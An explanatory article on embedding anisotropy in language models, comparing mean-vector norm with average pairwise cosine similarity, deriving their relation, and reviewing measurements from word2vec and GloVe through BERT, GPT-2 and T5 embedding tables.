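# Embedding anisotropy in language models: the mean vector, pairwise cosine similarity and differences between model families

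## The embedding table and the two ways of measuring a shared direction

Embedding anisotropy is the tendency of a language model's token vectors to point partly in the same direction. A language model splits text into small pieces called tokens, and for each token in its vocabulary it stores a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. If these vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two picked at random would on average be at right angles, and the average of all the vectors would be near the origin. In many trained models the typical angle is somewhat smaller, and the average is a measurable distance from the origin. Researchers described the effect in the word vectors of the 2010s and then in the language models BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019). Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, still show it in 2026, some strongly and some hardly at all.

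Researchers usually measure anisotropy by the length of the average vector and the average cosine similarity between pairs of vectors. These two measures can rank models differently. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which proposes building token vectors out of bytes, reports both for six open models, and the model with by far the longest average vector ranks only fourth by cosine similarity. Explaining this difference takes a few definitions and a little algebra.

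### From text to vectors

A tokenizer, a fixed program that ships with the model, first cuts text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or sometimes single bytes. The vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can produce. *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) gives a vocabulary size of roughly 30,000 to 50,000 tokens for the BERT family. Recent vocabularies are larger, with up to 262,144 rows in the embedding table of Google's Gemma 3.

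The embedding table is a matrix with one learned row per vocabulary token. For each input token, the model passes on a copy of that token's row. *MuonIO* (2026), a paper on training these tables, writes this step as the product of the table and a vector that is 1 at the token's index in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The rest of the text has no effect at this stage, so the token "bank" has the same row in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

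The layers after the embedding table mix information between positions, so from the first of these layers on, the vector for "bank" depends on the neighbouring tokens and is called a contextual representation. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared the two kinds of vector in three models and found that the contextual vectors of the inner layers were almost always more anisotropic than the input rows. A researcher can list a static table in full, but every new sentence produces new contextual representations, so any measurement of them depends on the texts used. Luisto restricts the survey's language-model examples to input rows for this reason. Most of the older literature measured contextual representations, and its numbers do not apply to embedding tables.

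The model also has a second matrix at its output end, called the unembedding table, output embedding or LM head. It too has one row per vocabulary token. The model takes the dot product of its final vector with each row to get one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Both matrices have a row for every token, so a model can use one matrix for both jobs, which is called weight tying. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) report in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* that two 2017 papers introduced it for recurrent networks, an older architecture, where it improved predictions and reduced the parameter count, and that BERT, GPT-2 and the first Gemma models adopted it. The reduction is large in small models. According to *D-SLR* (2026), a paper on compressing matrices, the embedding table has 262,144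 rows and 640 columns in Gemma 3 270M, about 63% of the model's parameters, and 128,256 rows and 2,048 columns in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, about 21%. Both models use weight tying, but most larger models do not. Lopardo and colleagues list Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 as untied, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family ties its models up to 4B parameters but not from 8B.

A tied model has one mean vector, while an untied model has two, which may differ a great deal. Lopardo and colleagues compared the two tables of an untied OLMo-1B model row by row and found an average cosine of 0.012, close to what unrelated vectors would give. Even after the best linear map from one table to the other, the average was only 0.574. A published anisotropy figure for an untied model is hard to use if the reader doesn't know which table was measured.

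### Lengths, directions and averages

The embedding table has N rows, each a vector of d numbers. The row norm is the Euclidean length of one row, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean vector is the average of all N rows, and the mean-vector norm is its length.

Multiplying the whole table by 10 also multiplies the mean-vector norm by 10, although no row changes direction. Dividing by the average row norm removes this dependence on scale. The result, the relative mean norm, ranges from 0, when the rows cancel out, to 1, when they all point the same way. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk, 2025) reports it for embedding tables alongside the mean-vector norm. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy, 2026) applies it to contextual representations under the name "mean-norm ratio".

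The cosine similarity of two rows is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for rows with the same direction, 0 for rows at right angles and −1 for rows with opposite directions, and multiplying either row by a positive number doesn't change it. Raw pairwise cosine is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different tokens, computed without first subtracting anything from the rows.

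Centring is that subtraction: take the mean vector away from every row, then compare. *Kronecker Embeddings* centres before looking up each token's nearest neighbours, on the ground that a large common direction pushes every cosine up, related and unrelated pairs alike, until the gap between them is hard to see. Centring also destroys the thing under study here. A centred table has a mean vector of exactly zero, whatever it looked like before. (The same paper describes its mean-vector norms as those of the "centered" tables, which must be a slip, since none of them is zero.)

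### The average cosine is a squared length

The two measures have an exact connection. Scale every row to length 1, so that only its direction remains, and let u be the average of these N unit vectors. Now add the unit vectors up and compute the squared length of the sum in two ways. The sum is N times u, so its squared length is N²‖u‖². Multiplying the sum out term by term instead gives the dot product of every unit vector with every unit vector. Each of the N products of a vector with itself equals 1. The other N(N − 1) products are the cosines between different tokens, and they add up to N(N − 1)C, where C is the raw pairwise cosine. So

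N²‖u‖² = N + N(N − 1)C

and therefore

C = (N‖u‖² − 1) / (N − 1).

This holds for any embedding table with no zero rows. The difference between ‖u‖² and C is (1 − ‖u‖²)/(N − 1), which is below 0.000008 for the 128,256 rows of Llama 3.2 1B. For any real vocabulary, the mean raw pairwise cosine is therefore almost exactly the squared length of the average direction. A researcher can compute it in one pass over the rows, without visiting the eight billion pairs.

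The average cosine is the square of the average direction's length, so when both are small, the cosine is much smaller than the length. An average cosine of 0.01 corresponds to a length of 0.1, and 0.04 corresponds to 0.2.

Going from u to the mean vector means putting the row lengths back. Write L for the average row norm. Each row is its length times its unit vector, and its length is L plus some deviation from L. Averaging over the table gives

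mean vector = L·u + the average of (row length − L) × (unit vector).

The second term is a covariance between how long a row is and where it points. If all rows have the same length it vanishes, and if length and direction are unrelated it is tiny, because the positive and negative deviations cancel. In those cases

mean-vector norm ≈ L × √C,

or, dividing by L, relative mean norm ≈ √C.

The numbers of Diera and colleagues allow a rough check. For three code models they give the lowest and highest values across layers of both the random-pair cosine and the mean-norm ratio. In CodeLlama the cosine runs from 0.74 to 0.97. The square roots of these two values are 0.86 and 0.98, and the measured ratio runs from 0.85 to 0.99. For the other two models, StarEncoder and Qwen2.5-Coder, the square roots match both ends of the measured range to two decimals. (The square roots are estimates, and they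 assume that the extremes of the two measures fall in the same layers.)

The agreement is close, but these contextual representations have a very strong shared direction, which makes the approximation unlikely to fail, so embedding tables are a harder test.

The formula can be far off, as an invented example shows. Suppose half the rows have length 0.1 and all point along one axis, while the other half have length 1 and point in random directions. After every row is scaled to length 1, their average has length 0.5, so C is 0.25 and the formula predicts a relative mean norm of 0.5. The true value is 0.05/0.55, about 0.09, because the rows that share a direction are too short to move the mean much. If the lengths are swapped, the true value is about 0.91, although C is still 0.25.

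The two measures weight pairs of rows differently. The raw pairwise cosine gives every pair equal weight. The square of the relative mean norm is also an average cosine, but it weights each pair by the product of the two rows' lengths. It also includes each row paired with itself, which contributes negligibly when the vocabulary is large. The two averages agree when long and short rows align equally with the same shared direction.

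Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, audited thirteen embedding tables and found that row norm often correlates with token frequency, positively in some tables and negatively in others. The rank correlation ranges from −0.46 in GPT-2 to +0.51 in EleutherAI's Pythia-12B. If common tokens also tend to point in a direction of their own, length and direction are related. The rows of Google's Gemma-4 all have the same norm by construction, so the relation between mean-vector norm and cosine is exact for that table.

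### A worked example, and what scaling does

In an invented table A, every row has length 1. Each row has a component of 0.5 along one fixed axis, and the rest, with length √0.75 or about 0.87, points in a random direction in the remaining dimensions. The random parts cancel when averaged over the table, so the mean vector has length 0.5. The cosine of two rows is 0.5 × 0.5 from the shared axis plus a random part that averages to zero, so the mean pairwise cosine C is 0.25.

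*LLaCO* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on text generation by diffusion, derives the general form of this construction. If a shared component makes up a fraction ρ of every row's squared length, the average cosine is ρ + (1 − ρ) times the average cosine of what remains. When the remainders are unrelated to one another, the average cosine is just ρ. In that case, an average raw pairwise cosine of 0.25 means that about a quarter of the typical row's squared length lies along the common direction.

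Table B has rows of length 10, each with a component of 2 along the shared axis. The average cosine between its rows is 4/100, or 0.04, and its mean vector has length 2.

| | Table A | Table A multiplied by 10 | Table B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average row norm | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Raw pairwise cosine | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mean-vector norm | 0.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Relative mean norm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

B is four times as anisotropic as A by mean-vector norm, but about one sixth as anisotropic by cosine. Multiplying A by 10 gives it the longer mean vector but doesn't change the cosines. The relative mean norm always ranks these two tables in the same order as the cosine, because all rows within each table have the same length.

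The scales of real embedding tables can differ by much more than a factor of ten. Luisto measured an average row norm of about 522 in T5-small, a Google model from 2019, and 1.4 in the uncased base version of BERT. Some of the difference between tables comes from width alone. In one of the training runs in *Kronecker Embeddings*, the GPT-style table began with random entries of standard deviation 0.02. With that initialization, the expected row length is roughly 0.02 × √d, or about 0.55 for a row of 768 numbers and 1.4 for a row of 5,120. A mean-vector norm is therefore hard to interpret without the average row norm. Papers often omit the row norm, but it can be estimated by dividing the mean-vector norm by √C, where C is the average pairwise cosine similarity.

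### Squared lengths add up

For any set of vectors, the average squared length exactly equals the squared length of the mean vector plus the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean vector. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, point out that this is the textbook formula for variance and use it to study contextual representations. For table A it gives 1 = 0.25 + 0.75, and for table B 100 = 4 + 96. When all rows have the same length, the squared length of the mean vector divided by the average squared length is again the average cosine.

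In their own application, they take all the vectors that one token produces in different sentences. In the sixth layer of BERT, the tokens "once" and "winked" have nearly the same average squared length, 494.1 and 485.6. For "winked", the mean accounts for 404.5 of this and the variance for 81.1. For "once", the mean accounts for 239.9 and the variance for 254.2, so its vectors change much more from sentence to sentence. Over a whole corpus, they divide the variance again, into a part within tokens and a part between tokens. This second division distinguishes static vectors from contextual ones. A static table has one vector per token, so its within-token variance is zero, and a high cosine between its vectors cannot come from context.

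### What a random table would show

To judge whether a measured value is large, we need to compare it with the value for a table with no structure, such as one filled with independent random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The average cosine between rows of this random table is 0 in expectation. Individual cosines scatter around 0 with variance 1/d, as Jia and colleagues note for random directions, so their typical size is 1/√d. Averaging N random rows gives a vector shorter than a typical row by a factor of about √N, so the relative mean norm is about 1/√N.

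For a table of the shape of Llama 3.2 1B, these baselines are 0.022 for the scatter of single cosines and 0.0028 for the relative mean norm. A cosine of 0.03 between two particular tokens is therefore unremarkable, but an average cosine of 0.03 over the whole table is far outside chance. In a random table of this shape, the average over all pairs would differ from zero by only about 0.0000002 (an estimate, from √(2/d)/N). Because statistical significance is never in doubt with these numbers, it is more useful to compare sizes. At an average cosine of 0.01, a typical row has about a tenth of its length along the shared direction, compared with about a fiftieth along an arbitrary direction.

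### What the measurer has to decide

Some measurement choices are rarely reported with the result. The first is whether to use all rows. Luisto computed every pair. Jia and colleagues drew 4,096 rows at random from each table and compared each with the whole remaining vocabulary. For one model with 130,061 usable rows, this gives more than 500 million pairs, enough that sampling does little harm. Sampling matters more for the relative mean norm, whose floor depends on the number of rows. In a perfectly random table, 1,000 rows give about 0.03, ten times the value for a full table of 128,256. The −1 in the cosine formula removes this floor, provided the calculation excludes the cosine of each row with itself.

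Unused rows are another problem, because embedding tables often have more rows than the tokenizer has tokens. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, count 248,320 rows in Qwen3.8-27B, of which the tokenizer uses 248,077. The 243 padding rows have a median norm of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In MiniCPM5-2B, a small Chinese model, 478 reserved rows are all zeros in the embedding table, so their cosines are undefined. In the unembedding table, those 478 rows are identical, so their cosines with each other are 1. Pairs among them are such a small fraction of all pairs that they add only an estimated 0.00001 to the average cosine.

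Rows that are not padding can also be nearly zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, searched 291 open-weight repositories for embedding rows shorter than a millionth. To exclude tokens that no text can produce, they converted each such token to text, tokenized that text again, alone and inside eight phrase templates, and kept the token only if it reappeared. They found such rows in 67 of the 190 untied models and none of the 101 tied models. They explain that an untied embedding row receives a training signal only when its token occurs, while weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every update, pulls the row towards zero. In a tied table, each row also serves as an output row, and the softmax sends every output row a signal at each step.

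Such rows affect the three measures differently. Suppose a tenth of the rows in table A had decayed in this way. They would keep their random initial directions, because shrinking a row does not turn it. The mean-vector norm would fall from 0.5 to 0.45 and the raw pairwise cosine from 0.25 to about 0.20. The relative mean norm would stay at 0.5, because rows with almost no length add almost nothing to its numerator or denominator. Real tables have far fewer short rows. Qwen3.8-27B has the largest share in Quemy's audit, and only 3,924 of its rows (1.6%) fall below half the median norm. The treatment of unused tokens may therefore shift a figure by a few percent, but it will not explain a tenfold gap between two models. Jia and colleagues set a good standard by stating their rule in full. They excluded special tokens, rows without a tokenizer entry and rows shorter than 10⁻¹², and they did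 not centre.

The choice with the largest potential effect is whether each token counts once or as often as it occurs. Measurements on the embedding table normally count each row once. Ethayarajh's baseline is the average cosine between 1,000 words drawn from all word occurrences in a set of sentences, so words are sampled in proportion to their frequency. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira's corpus-wide mean vector also weights tokens by frequency. The two weightings emphasize almost entirely different parts of the vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the 256 single-byte tokens of Qwen3.8, about 0.1% of its rows, make up between 18.5% and 21.9% of the tokens in plausible mixtures of training text, because the tokenizer uses one such token for every digit and most punctuation marks. Quemy ran the same model's tokenizer over a standard English corpus of Wikipedia text and found that it used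 a quarter of the vocabulary, so an average over the table's rows consists mostly of tokens that never occur in that corpus.

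## Word vectors, BERT and GPT-2, 2016 to 2019

Before BERT, researchers usually trained a table of word vectors by itself and then reused it in other programs. The main methods were word2vec (2013), which trains the vectors to predict which words occur near each other, and GloVe (2014), which fits them to counts of how often words occur together. Both produce a static table with one row per word, so findings about these rows apply more directly to today's embedding tables than most of what researchers later measured inside BERT and GPT-2.

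### An assumption of even spread

Theorists at first expected word vectors to have no shared direction. In *RAND-WALK*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2015) set out to explain why the dot product of two words' vectors roughly matches their pointwise mutual information (PMI), the logarithm of how much more often the two words occur together than chance would predict. In their model of text, a vector c that represents the current topic moves in a slow random walk. At each step, the probability of each word is proportional to exp(c·v), where v is that word's vector. Dividing these values by Z(c), their sum over the whole vocabulary, gives the probabilities.

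This sum is where even spread matters. The probability that two words occur side by side is an average over all topics, and every term in the average has such sums in its denominator. If the word vectors are random draws with no preferred direction, then, as Arora and colleagues prove, Z(c) is close to one constant Z for nearly every c. The constant comes out of the average, and what remains is a standard integral:

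log p(w) ≈ ‖v‖²/2d − log Z

log p(w, w′) ≈ ‖v + v′‖²/2d − 2 log Z

Here d is the number of entries in each vector, and v and v′ are the vectors of the words w and w′. Subtracting the two single-word values from the pair's value gives PMI ≈ v·v′/d, the regularity they wanted to explain. The first formula also predicts that frequent words have long vectors.

They checked the assumption on vectors for 68,430 words, trained on about 3 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. For 1,000 random choices of c, the sum Z(c) mostly stayed between 0.9 and 1.1 times its average. They also computed the table's singular values, which measure how far its rows extend along each of d perpendicular directions. The smallest was 11 and the quadratic mean was 34.3, which they considered close enough to the values for a random matrix. The squared length of a word's vector rose with the logarithm of its frequency (correlation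 0.75). They concluded that word vectors are spread fairly uniformly in space.

Neither of the two checks on spread could have revealed a shared direction of moderate size. Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, measured a published RAND-WALK table with the same 68,430 words and found an average row norm of 2.27 and a mean vector of length 0.70. It appears to be the same table, because rows of length 2.27 with 300 entries give a quadratic mean singular value of 34.3, matching Arora and colleagues' figure. The sum Z(c) equals the corresponding sum for the centred table multiplied by exp(c·m), where m is the mean vector. In 300 dimensions a random c is almost at right angles to m, with a typical cosine of 0.06. At the length Arora and colleagues chose for c, the factor exp(c·m) then differs from 1 by only an estimated 7%, well within their band of 0.9 to 1.1. The factor would be 3.4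 for a c pointing along m and 0.29 for one pointing the opposite way. The singular-value check would also miss a shared direction of this size, because it concerns the smallest singular value and a mean vector raises the largest. With this mean vector, the largest singular value must be at least an estimated 183, more than five times the quadratic mean.

The theory is compatible with this because it needs Z(c) to be constant only for most topics. A weaker version of the assumption, also from Arora and colleagues, requires Z(c) to be close to a constant for almost all c and the table's singular values to behave like those of a random matrix, which mainly means that the smallest is not far below their quadratic mean. Both conditions allow a moderate mean vector. Mu and Viswanath weaken the assumption further by letting the word vectors spread evenly around a point some distance from the origin,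 and show that the link between dot products and PMI still approximately holds. A table can therefore count as isotropic under this theory even if the length of its mean vector is about 30% of the average row length.

### The two tables of skip-gram

Mimno and Thompson (2017) made a much stronger claim about word2vec in *The strange geometry of skip-gram with negative sampling*. Skip-gram is the variant of word2vec that predicts a word's neighbours from the word itself. It trains one table of word vectors and one of context vectors, and users normally keep only the word vectors. For each pair of neighbouring words in the text, training moves the word's vector towards the neighbour's context vector and away from the context vectors of S randomly drawn words, the negative samples.

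Mimno and Thompson trained such vectors, with 50 dimensions each, for about 70,000 words on a small Wikipedia corpus. They sampled 100 words from each of four frequency bands and took the dot product of each word's vector with the sample's mean vector. All of the products were large and positive. The context vectors had negative dot products with the same mean, and nearly every dot product between a word vector and a context vector was negative. They describe the word vectors as occupying "a narrow cone" opposite the context vectors.

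They trace the effect to the negative samples. The strength of each push or pull depends on the model's current estimate that a pair is real. At the start, all dot products are near zero and the estimate is about 0.5 for every pair, so with five negative samples per real pair (S = 5), the pushes together are five times as strong as the pull. This drives the two tables of vectors apart. Once the dot products between them are negative, the estimate for random pairs falls, each push weakens, and the forces approach a balance. For "tuesday", the average pull was 0.693 and the average push was 0.138, almost exactly a fifth as strong. For "the", the averages were 0.581 and 0.182, so the five pushes together still outweighed the pull.

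An experiment supports this explanation. Mimno and Thompson varied S from 1 to 15, with ten random initializations for each value, and the average dot product with the mean vector rose as S increased. The initialization made no visible difference. Changing the size of the text window had little effect on the pattern, and longer vectors gave a modest increase. In skip-gram, a training setting therefore controls the strength of the shared direction. A language model's loss has no setting quite like S, but it also pushes vectors away from wrong answers, and later accounts of anisotropy start from this effect.

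GloVe behaved differently in their comparison. Its word and context vectors were close to noisy copies of each other, and its frequent and rare words lay on opposite sides of the space. Rare words had negative dot products with a mean that weighted the four frequency bands equally. The signs reversed when the mean was taken over the whole table, because rare words make up most of the vocabulary. A GloVe table can therefore have a substantial mean vector that mostly reflects its rare words.

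The shared direction hardly affected how well the skip-gram vectors did on two standard tests, SimLex and MEN, which compare the cosines of word pairs with human ratings of how similar the words are. After Mimno and Thompson subtracted the mean vector, the rank correlation with the ratings fell from 0.283 to 0.271 on SimLex and rose from 0.556 to 0.575 on MEN.

### Subtracting the mean and more

Mu and Viswanath focused on the mean vector. They list the average row norm and the norm of the mean vector for five English embedding tables, all with 300 entries per row. The last column, the ratio of these two norms, is an estimate. CBOW, the other variant of word2vec, predicts a word from the average of its neighbours' vectors.

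| Table | Training text | Average row norm | Mean-vector norm | Relative mean norm (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | Common Crawl | 8.30 | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Skip-gram | Wikipedia | 2.32 | 1.25 | 0.54 |
| RAND-WALK | Wikipedia | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| word2vec | Google News | 2.04 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
| CBOW | Wikipedia | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Their text gives the ratio as roughly 1/6 to 1/2, but the lowest value among these tables is about 1/4. The results are also an early example of the two kinds of measure disagreeing. GloVe has by far the longest mean vector, 2.5 times that of skip-gram, but skip-gram has the strongest shared direction relative to the length of its rows. This agrees with Mimno and Thompson's finding for skip-gram, although "narrow cone" is a strong phrase for it. At a relative mean norm of 0.54, a typical row is about 57 degrees from the shared direction, and two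 typical rows are about 73 degrees apart. Both angles are estimates that assume row length and direction are unrelated.

The mean vector was only part of the unevenness. After subtracting it, Mu and Viswanath found that much of the remaining squared length still lay in about ten directions out of 300. The leading ones encode word frequency to a large extent. They proposed a procedure in two steps:

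1. Subtract the mean vector from every row.
2. Find the D directions along which the centred rows vary most (the top principal components) and remove each row's component along them.

"All-but-the-Top" suggests setting D, the number of strongest directions removed, to about a hundredth of the word vectors' dimension. Its main tests use 3 for word2vec and 2 for GloVe. Removing the strongest directions is unusual, since noise reduction normally discards the weakest.

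Both steps follow from the sum Z(c) in the theory of Arora and colleagues. Mu and Viswanath define isotropy as the smallest value of Z(c) divided by the largest, over all c of length 1. This ratio is 1 when Z(c) is constant. Expanding the exponentials as a power series gives a first-order term proportional to c·m, which is the same for every c only if the mean vector is zero. The second-order term is the same for every c only if all singular values are equal, and removing the largest ones brings the table closer to that condition. By their approximate calculation, the procedure raised the ratio from 0.7 to 0.95 for word2vec and from 0.065 to 0.6 for GloVe. The ratio also depends on scale. Halving every GloVe row would raise it without changing any row's direction, so part of the gap between word2vec and GloVe comes from GloVe's rows being four times as long.

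The gains varied by task. On seven sets of human similarity ratings, the correlation rose by an average of 1.7 points out of 100 across both tables. GloVe gained more than word2vec but lost 2.6 points on one set. When Mu and Viswanath grouped words into categories, word2vec improved on all three test sets, while GloVe improved on one and scored the same on the other two. Scores on analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to what" rose by only 0.4 points on average. Mu and Viswanath suggest that solving an analogy means subtracting one word vector from another, which already cancels the common vector.

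The largest gain came on sentence similarity, where a sentence's vector is the average of its words' vectors. GloVe's score rose from 49.19 to 56.76, while word2vec's rose only from 60.88 to 61.45. Averaging amplifies a shared direction, because the shared part survives in full while the unrelated parts partly cancel. For GloVe, the shared direction accounts for about 14% of a typical word vector's squared length but about 63% of that of a ten-word average. The figures for word2vec are similar, at 11% and 56%. These estimates treat the words in a sentence as unrelated. If the mean vector were the main problem, word2vec should have gained almost as much as GloVe.

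These comparisons apply both steps at once, so they cannot show how much of the benefit came from centring. Mimno and Thompson only centred the vectors, and found a small loss on one set of ratings and a small gain on another. Mu and Viswanath also report a preliminary experiment in which a neural network that took the vectors as input learned on its own to reproduce the effect of subtracting the mean. Later papers often overlook that the comparisons combine two steps. Ethayarajh, for example, credits the improvements to subtracting the mean alone.

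### Contextual vectors in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2

By 2019 most researchers had moved on to models that compute a new vector for a word each time it occurs. Ethayarajh studied three of them: ELMo, a recurrent network with two hidden layers, and the twelve-layer versions of BERT (base, cased) and GPT-2. Ethayarajh wanted to know how strongly the vectors depend on context, and originally measured anisotropy as a control.

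The input sentences came from public sentence-similarity test sets from 2012 to 2016, in which many words recur in different sentences. Ethayarajh left out words found in fewer than five contexts. The main measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between the vectors of one word in different sentences. A self-similarity of 0.95 means that context hardly matters if unrelated words have an average cosine of 0. If their average is 0.99, the word's vectors differ from one another more than those of random words do, and context matters a great deal. Ethayarajh therefore computed a baseline for each layer, the average cosine among 1,000 randomly drawn word occurrences.

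The baseline cosine between random words was high in nearly every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. In BERT and ELMo it was generally higher in the upper layers, though BERT's last layer was much less anisotropic than the one before it. The vectors in these models lie in narrower cones than those in the word-vector tables. An average cosine of 0.6 puts a typical vector an estimated 39 degrees from the shared direction, and an average near 1 puts it within a few degrees.

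With the baseline subtracted, self-similarity fell from layer to layer in all three models, so higher layers depend more on context. Words such as "the" and "of" were among the most context-dependent although they have few distinct meanings, which suggests that the variety of a word's contexts matters more than its number of meanings. Words in the same sentence became more similar to each other in ELMo's upper layers. In BERT's upper layers they became less similar but remained closer than random words, and in GPT-2 they were no closer than random words. On average, a single static vector could account for less than 5% of the variance among a word's contextual vectors in any layer of any model. Before this subtraction, the figure was around 30% in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, which Ethayarajh attributes to the model's extreme anisotropy.

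Ethayarajh also made static vectors from contextual ones by taking the first principal component of each word's contextual vectors. The components from BERT's first layer beat GloVe on seven of nine benchmarks. Those from GPT-2's last layer did badly, with a correlation of about zero on MEN, where GloVe scored 0.216. Ethayarajh links the weak results to how context-specific the last-layer vectors are.

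The input layer is the most relevant one for embedding tables, but the evidence about it is thin. Ethayarajh treats it as layer 0, a comparison point without context. Its average cosine was near zero only in ELMo, which builds input vectors from a word's characters. In BERT and GPT-2 it was above zero but lower than in almost all later layers. Ethayarajh concluded that high anisotropy is inherent in contextualization, or at least a by-product of it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because skip-gram tables have a strong shared direction and no context, as Ethayarajh acknowledges. The layer 0 measurements also don't describe the embedding table exactly, because BERT and GPT-2 add a position vector to each token's row before the first layer, and because the 1,000 samples favour frequent words.

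The paper's inconsistent wording makes the result easy to overextend. Its opening list of findings reports anisotropy in all layers of all three models, but the detailed results limit the claim to "non-input" layers, and the main figure's caption excludes ELMo's input layer. Luisto credits Ethayarajh with having already noticed that the cosines between input embeddings are mostly positive. This is fair for layer 0, but the best-known values, 0.6 and nearly 1, come from deeper layers of GPT-2.

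Many papers use "embeddings" for vectors at any depth, which adds to the confusion. When Bihani and Rayz (2021) describe the extreme anisotropy of "GPT-2 embeddings" in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, they mean contextual representations. They repeated the random-word measurement on BERT, GPT-2 and two later models, XLNet and ELECTRA, using sentences annotated with word meanings. GPT-2 and XLNet had higher average cosines than BERT and ELECTRA. The ten strongest directions accounted for up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2, compared with 17% to 24% in BERT. In GPT-2's middle layers, most of this variance was in a single direction.

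They found that ELECTRA's vectors formed several dense, widely separated groups. Pairs within a group were very similar and pairs across groups were not, so the average cosine over random pairs was low even though the vectors were far from evenly spread. A low average cosine therefore rules out one strong common direction, but not other kinds of anisotropy.

### The tables of the same generation

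Luisto measured thirteen embedding tables, most of them from models of 2018 and 2019. RoBERTa is a retrained version of BERT, XLM-RoBERTa is its multilingual counterpart, and DistilBERT is a smaller model trained to imitate BERT. "Uncased" models convert all text to lower case first. The first two columns of numbers are Luisto's, rounded. The last column is an estimate, calculated as the average row norm times the square root of the cosine. It is accurate when row length and direction are unrelated.

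| Embedding table | Raw pairwise cosine | Average row norm | Mean-vector norm (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT-base-uncased | 0.53 | 1.66 | 1.21 |
| BERT-base-uncased | 0.44 | 1.40 | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.32 | 4.32 | 2.46 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.31 | 3.68 | 2.05 |
| BERT-large-uncased | 0.30 | 1.46 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 | 0.27 | 3.96 | 2.05 |
| XLM-RoBERTa-base | 0.20 | 5.87 | 2.60 |
| BERT-large-cased | 0.17 | 1.52 | 0.63 |
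| BERT-base-cased | 0.14 | 1.29 | 0.48 |
| T5-large | 0.12 | 457 | 156 |
| T5-base | 0.061 | 518 | 128 |
| T5-small | 0.057 | 522 | 125 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.023 | 3.63 | 0.56 |

GPT-2's embedding table has an average cosine of 0.27, less than half the value in the model's middle layers and about a quarter of that in its last. Its shared direction is about as strong as that of the skip-gram table that Mu and Viswanath trained, with a relative mean norm of 0.52 (an estimate) against 0.54. Ethayarajh used the cased BERT model, so the BERT layers in that study should be compared with the cased table's average cosine of 0.14, not the uncased table's 0.44.

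Models from one family can differ as much as models from different families. The clearest case is English RoBERTa, where the cosine similarity is 0.023 for the base model's embedding table and 0.32 for the large model's. The uncased BERT-base table has three times the cosine similarity of the cased one. GPT-2 and GPT-2 medium have similar values, as do T5-small and T5-base, but T5-large has about twice the value of the two smaller T5 models. A claim such as "BERT's embeddings are anisotropic" therefore can't be checked unless it gives the exact version.

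The averages also don't show how often the cosines are negative. In GPT-2 the cosines have a mean of 0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.054, so a negative cosine would be very rare. RoBERTa-base has the same standard deviation but a mean of 0.023, and more than a quarter of its pairs have negative cosines. Both standard deviations are larger than the 0.036 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions, so these tables contain structure beyond the shared direction. Luisto also found that, once shifted and rescaled, all the distributions look much alike and close to normal, but was unsure whether this was surprising.

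The two measures rank these tables very differently. DistilBERT has the highest cosine but the eighth-longest mean vector. The three T5 models rank tenth, eleventh and twelfth by cosine, yet their mean vectors are the longest by a factor of nearly fifty. Over all thirteen tables, the rank correlation between the cosine and the estimated mean-vector norm is about −0.14, so the two orders are nearly unrelated. Without T5 it rises to 0.49, so T5 is the largest source of disagreement but not the only one.

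The estimates of the mean vector's length could be wrong if long rows point in different directions from short ones, as frequent words do in some word-vector tables. The error cannot exceed the standard deviation of the row norms times √(1 − C), where C is the average cosine. With Luisto's figures, this gives lengths of 0.93 ± 0.15 for BERT-base-uncased, 2.05 ± 0.37 for GPT-2 and 125 ± 64 for T5-small. The error would be this large only if all the variation in direction lay along one axis and followed row length perfectly. The reversals would remain even then. GPT-2's mean vector would be at least 1.68 long and that of BERT-base-uncased at most 1.08, although BERT has the higher average cosine, and T5-small's would be at least 60 long.

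### Why T5's rows are so long

The rows of T5's embedding table are about 370 times as long as those of BERT-base-uncased, partly because of how the table is initialized. Hugging Face's version of T5 follows Google's original implementation and fills the table with random numbers of standard deviation 1. In T5-small, where each row has 512 entries, the starting length is about √512, or 22.6. A 768-entry row in a GPT-style table, initialized with standard deviation 0.02, starts at about 0.55.

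T5 also uses this table to score output tokens, where the long initial rows would normally cause trouble. The code avoids this by multiplying the model's final vector by 1/√d, which is 0.044 for T5-small, before taking dot products with the rows. A normalization step has just rescaled the final vector, so its initial length is also about 22.6. Multiplying by 1/√d reduces the typical size of the first scores from about 22 to about 1. At 22, the softmax would put almost all the probability on a few arbitrary tokens. Transformers' *Fix T5 v1.1 detection*, a note on a later bug fix, shows that only the original T5 needs this scaling, not the revised T5 v1.1, and that the library recognizes the original by its weight-tying setting.

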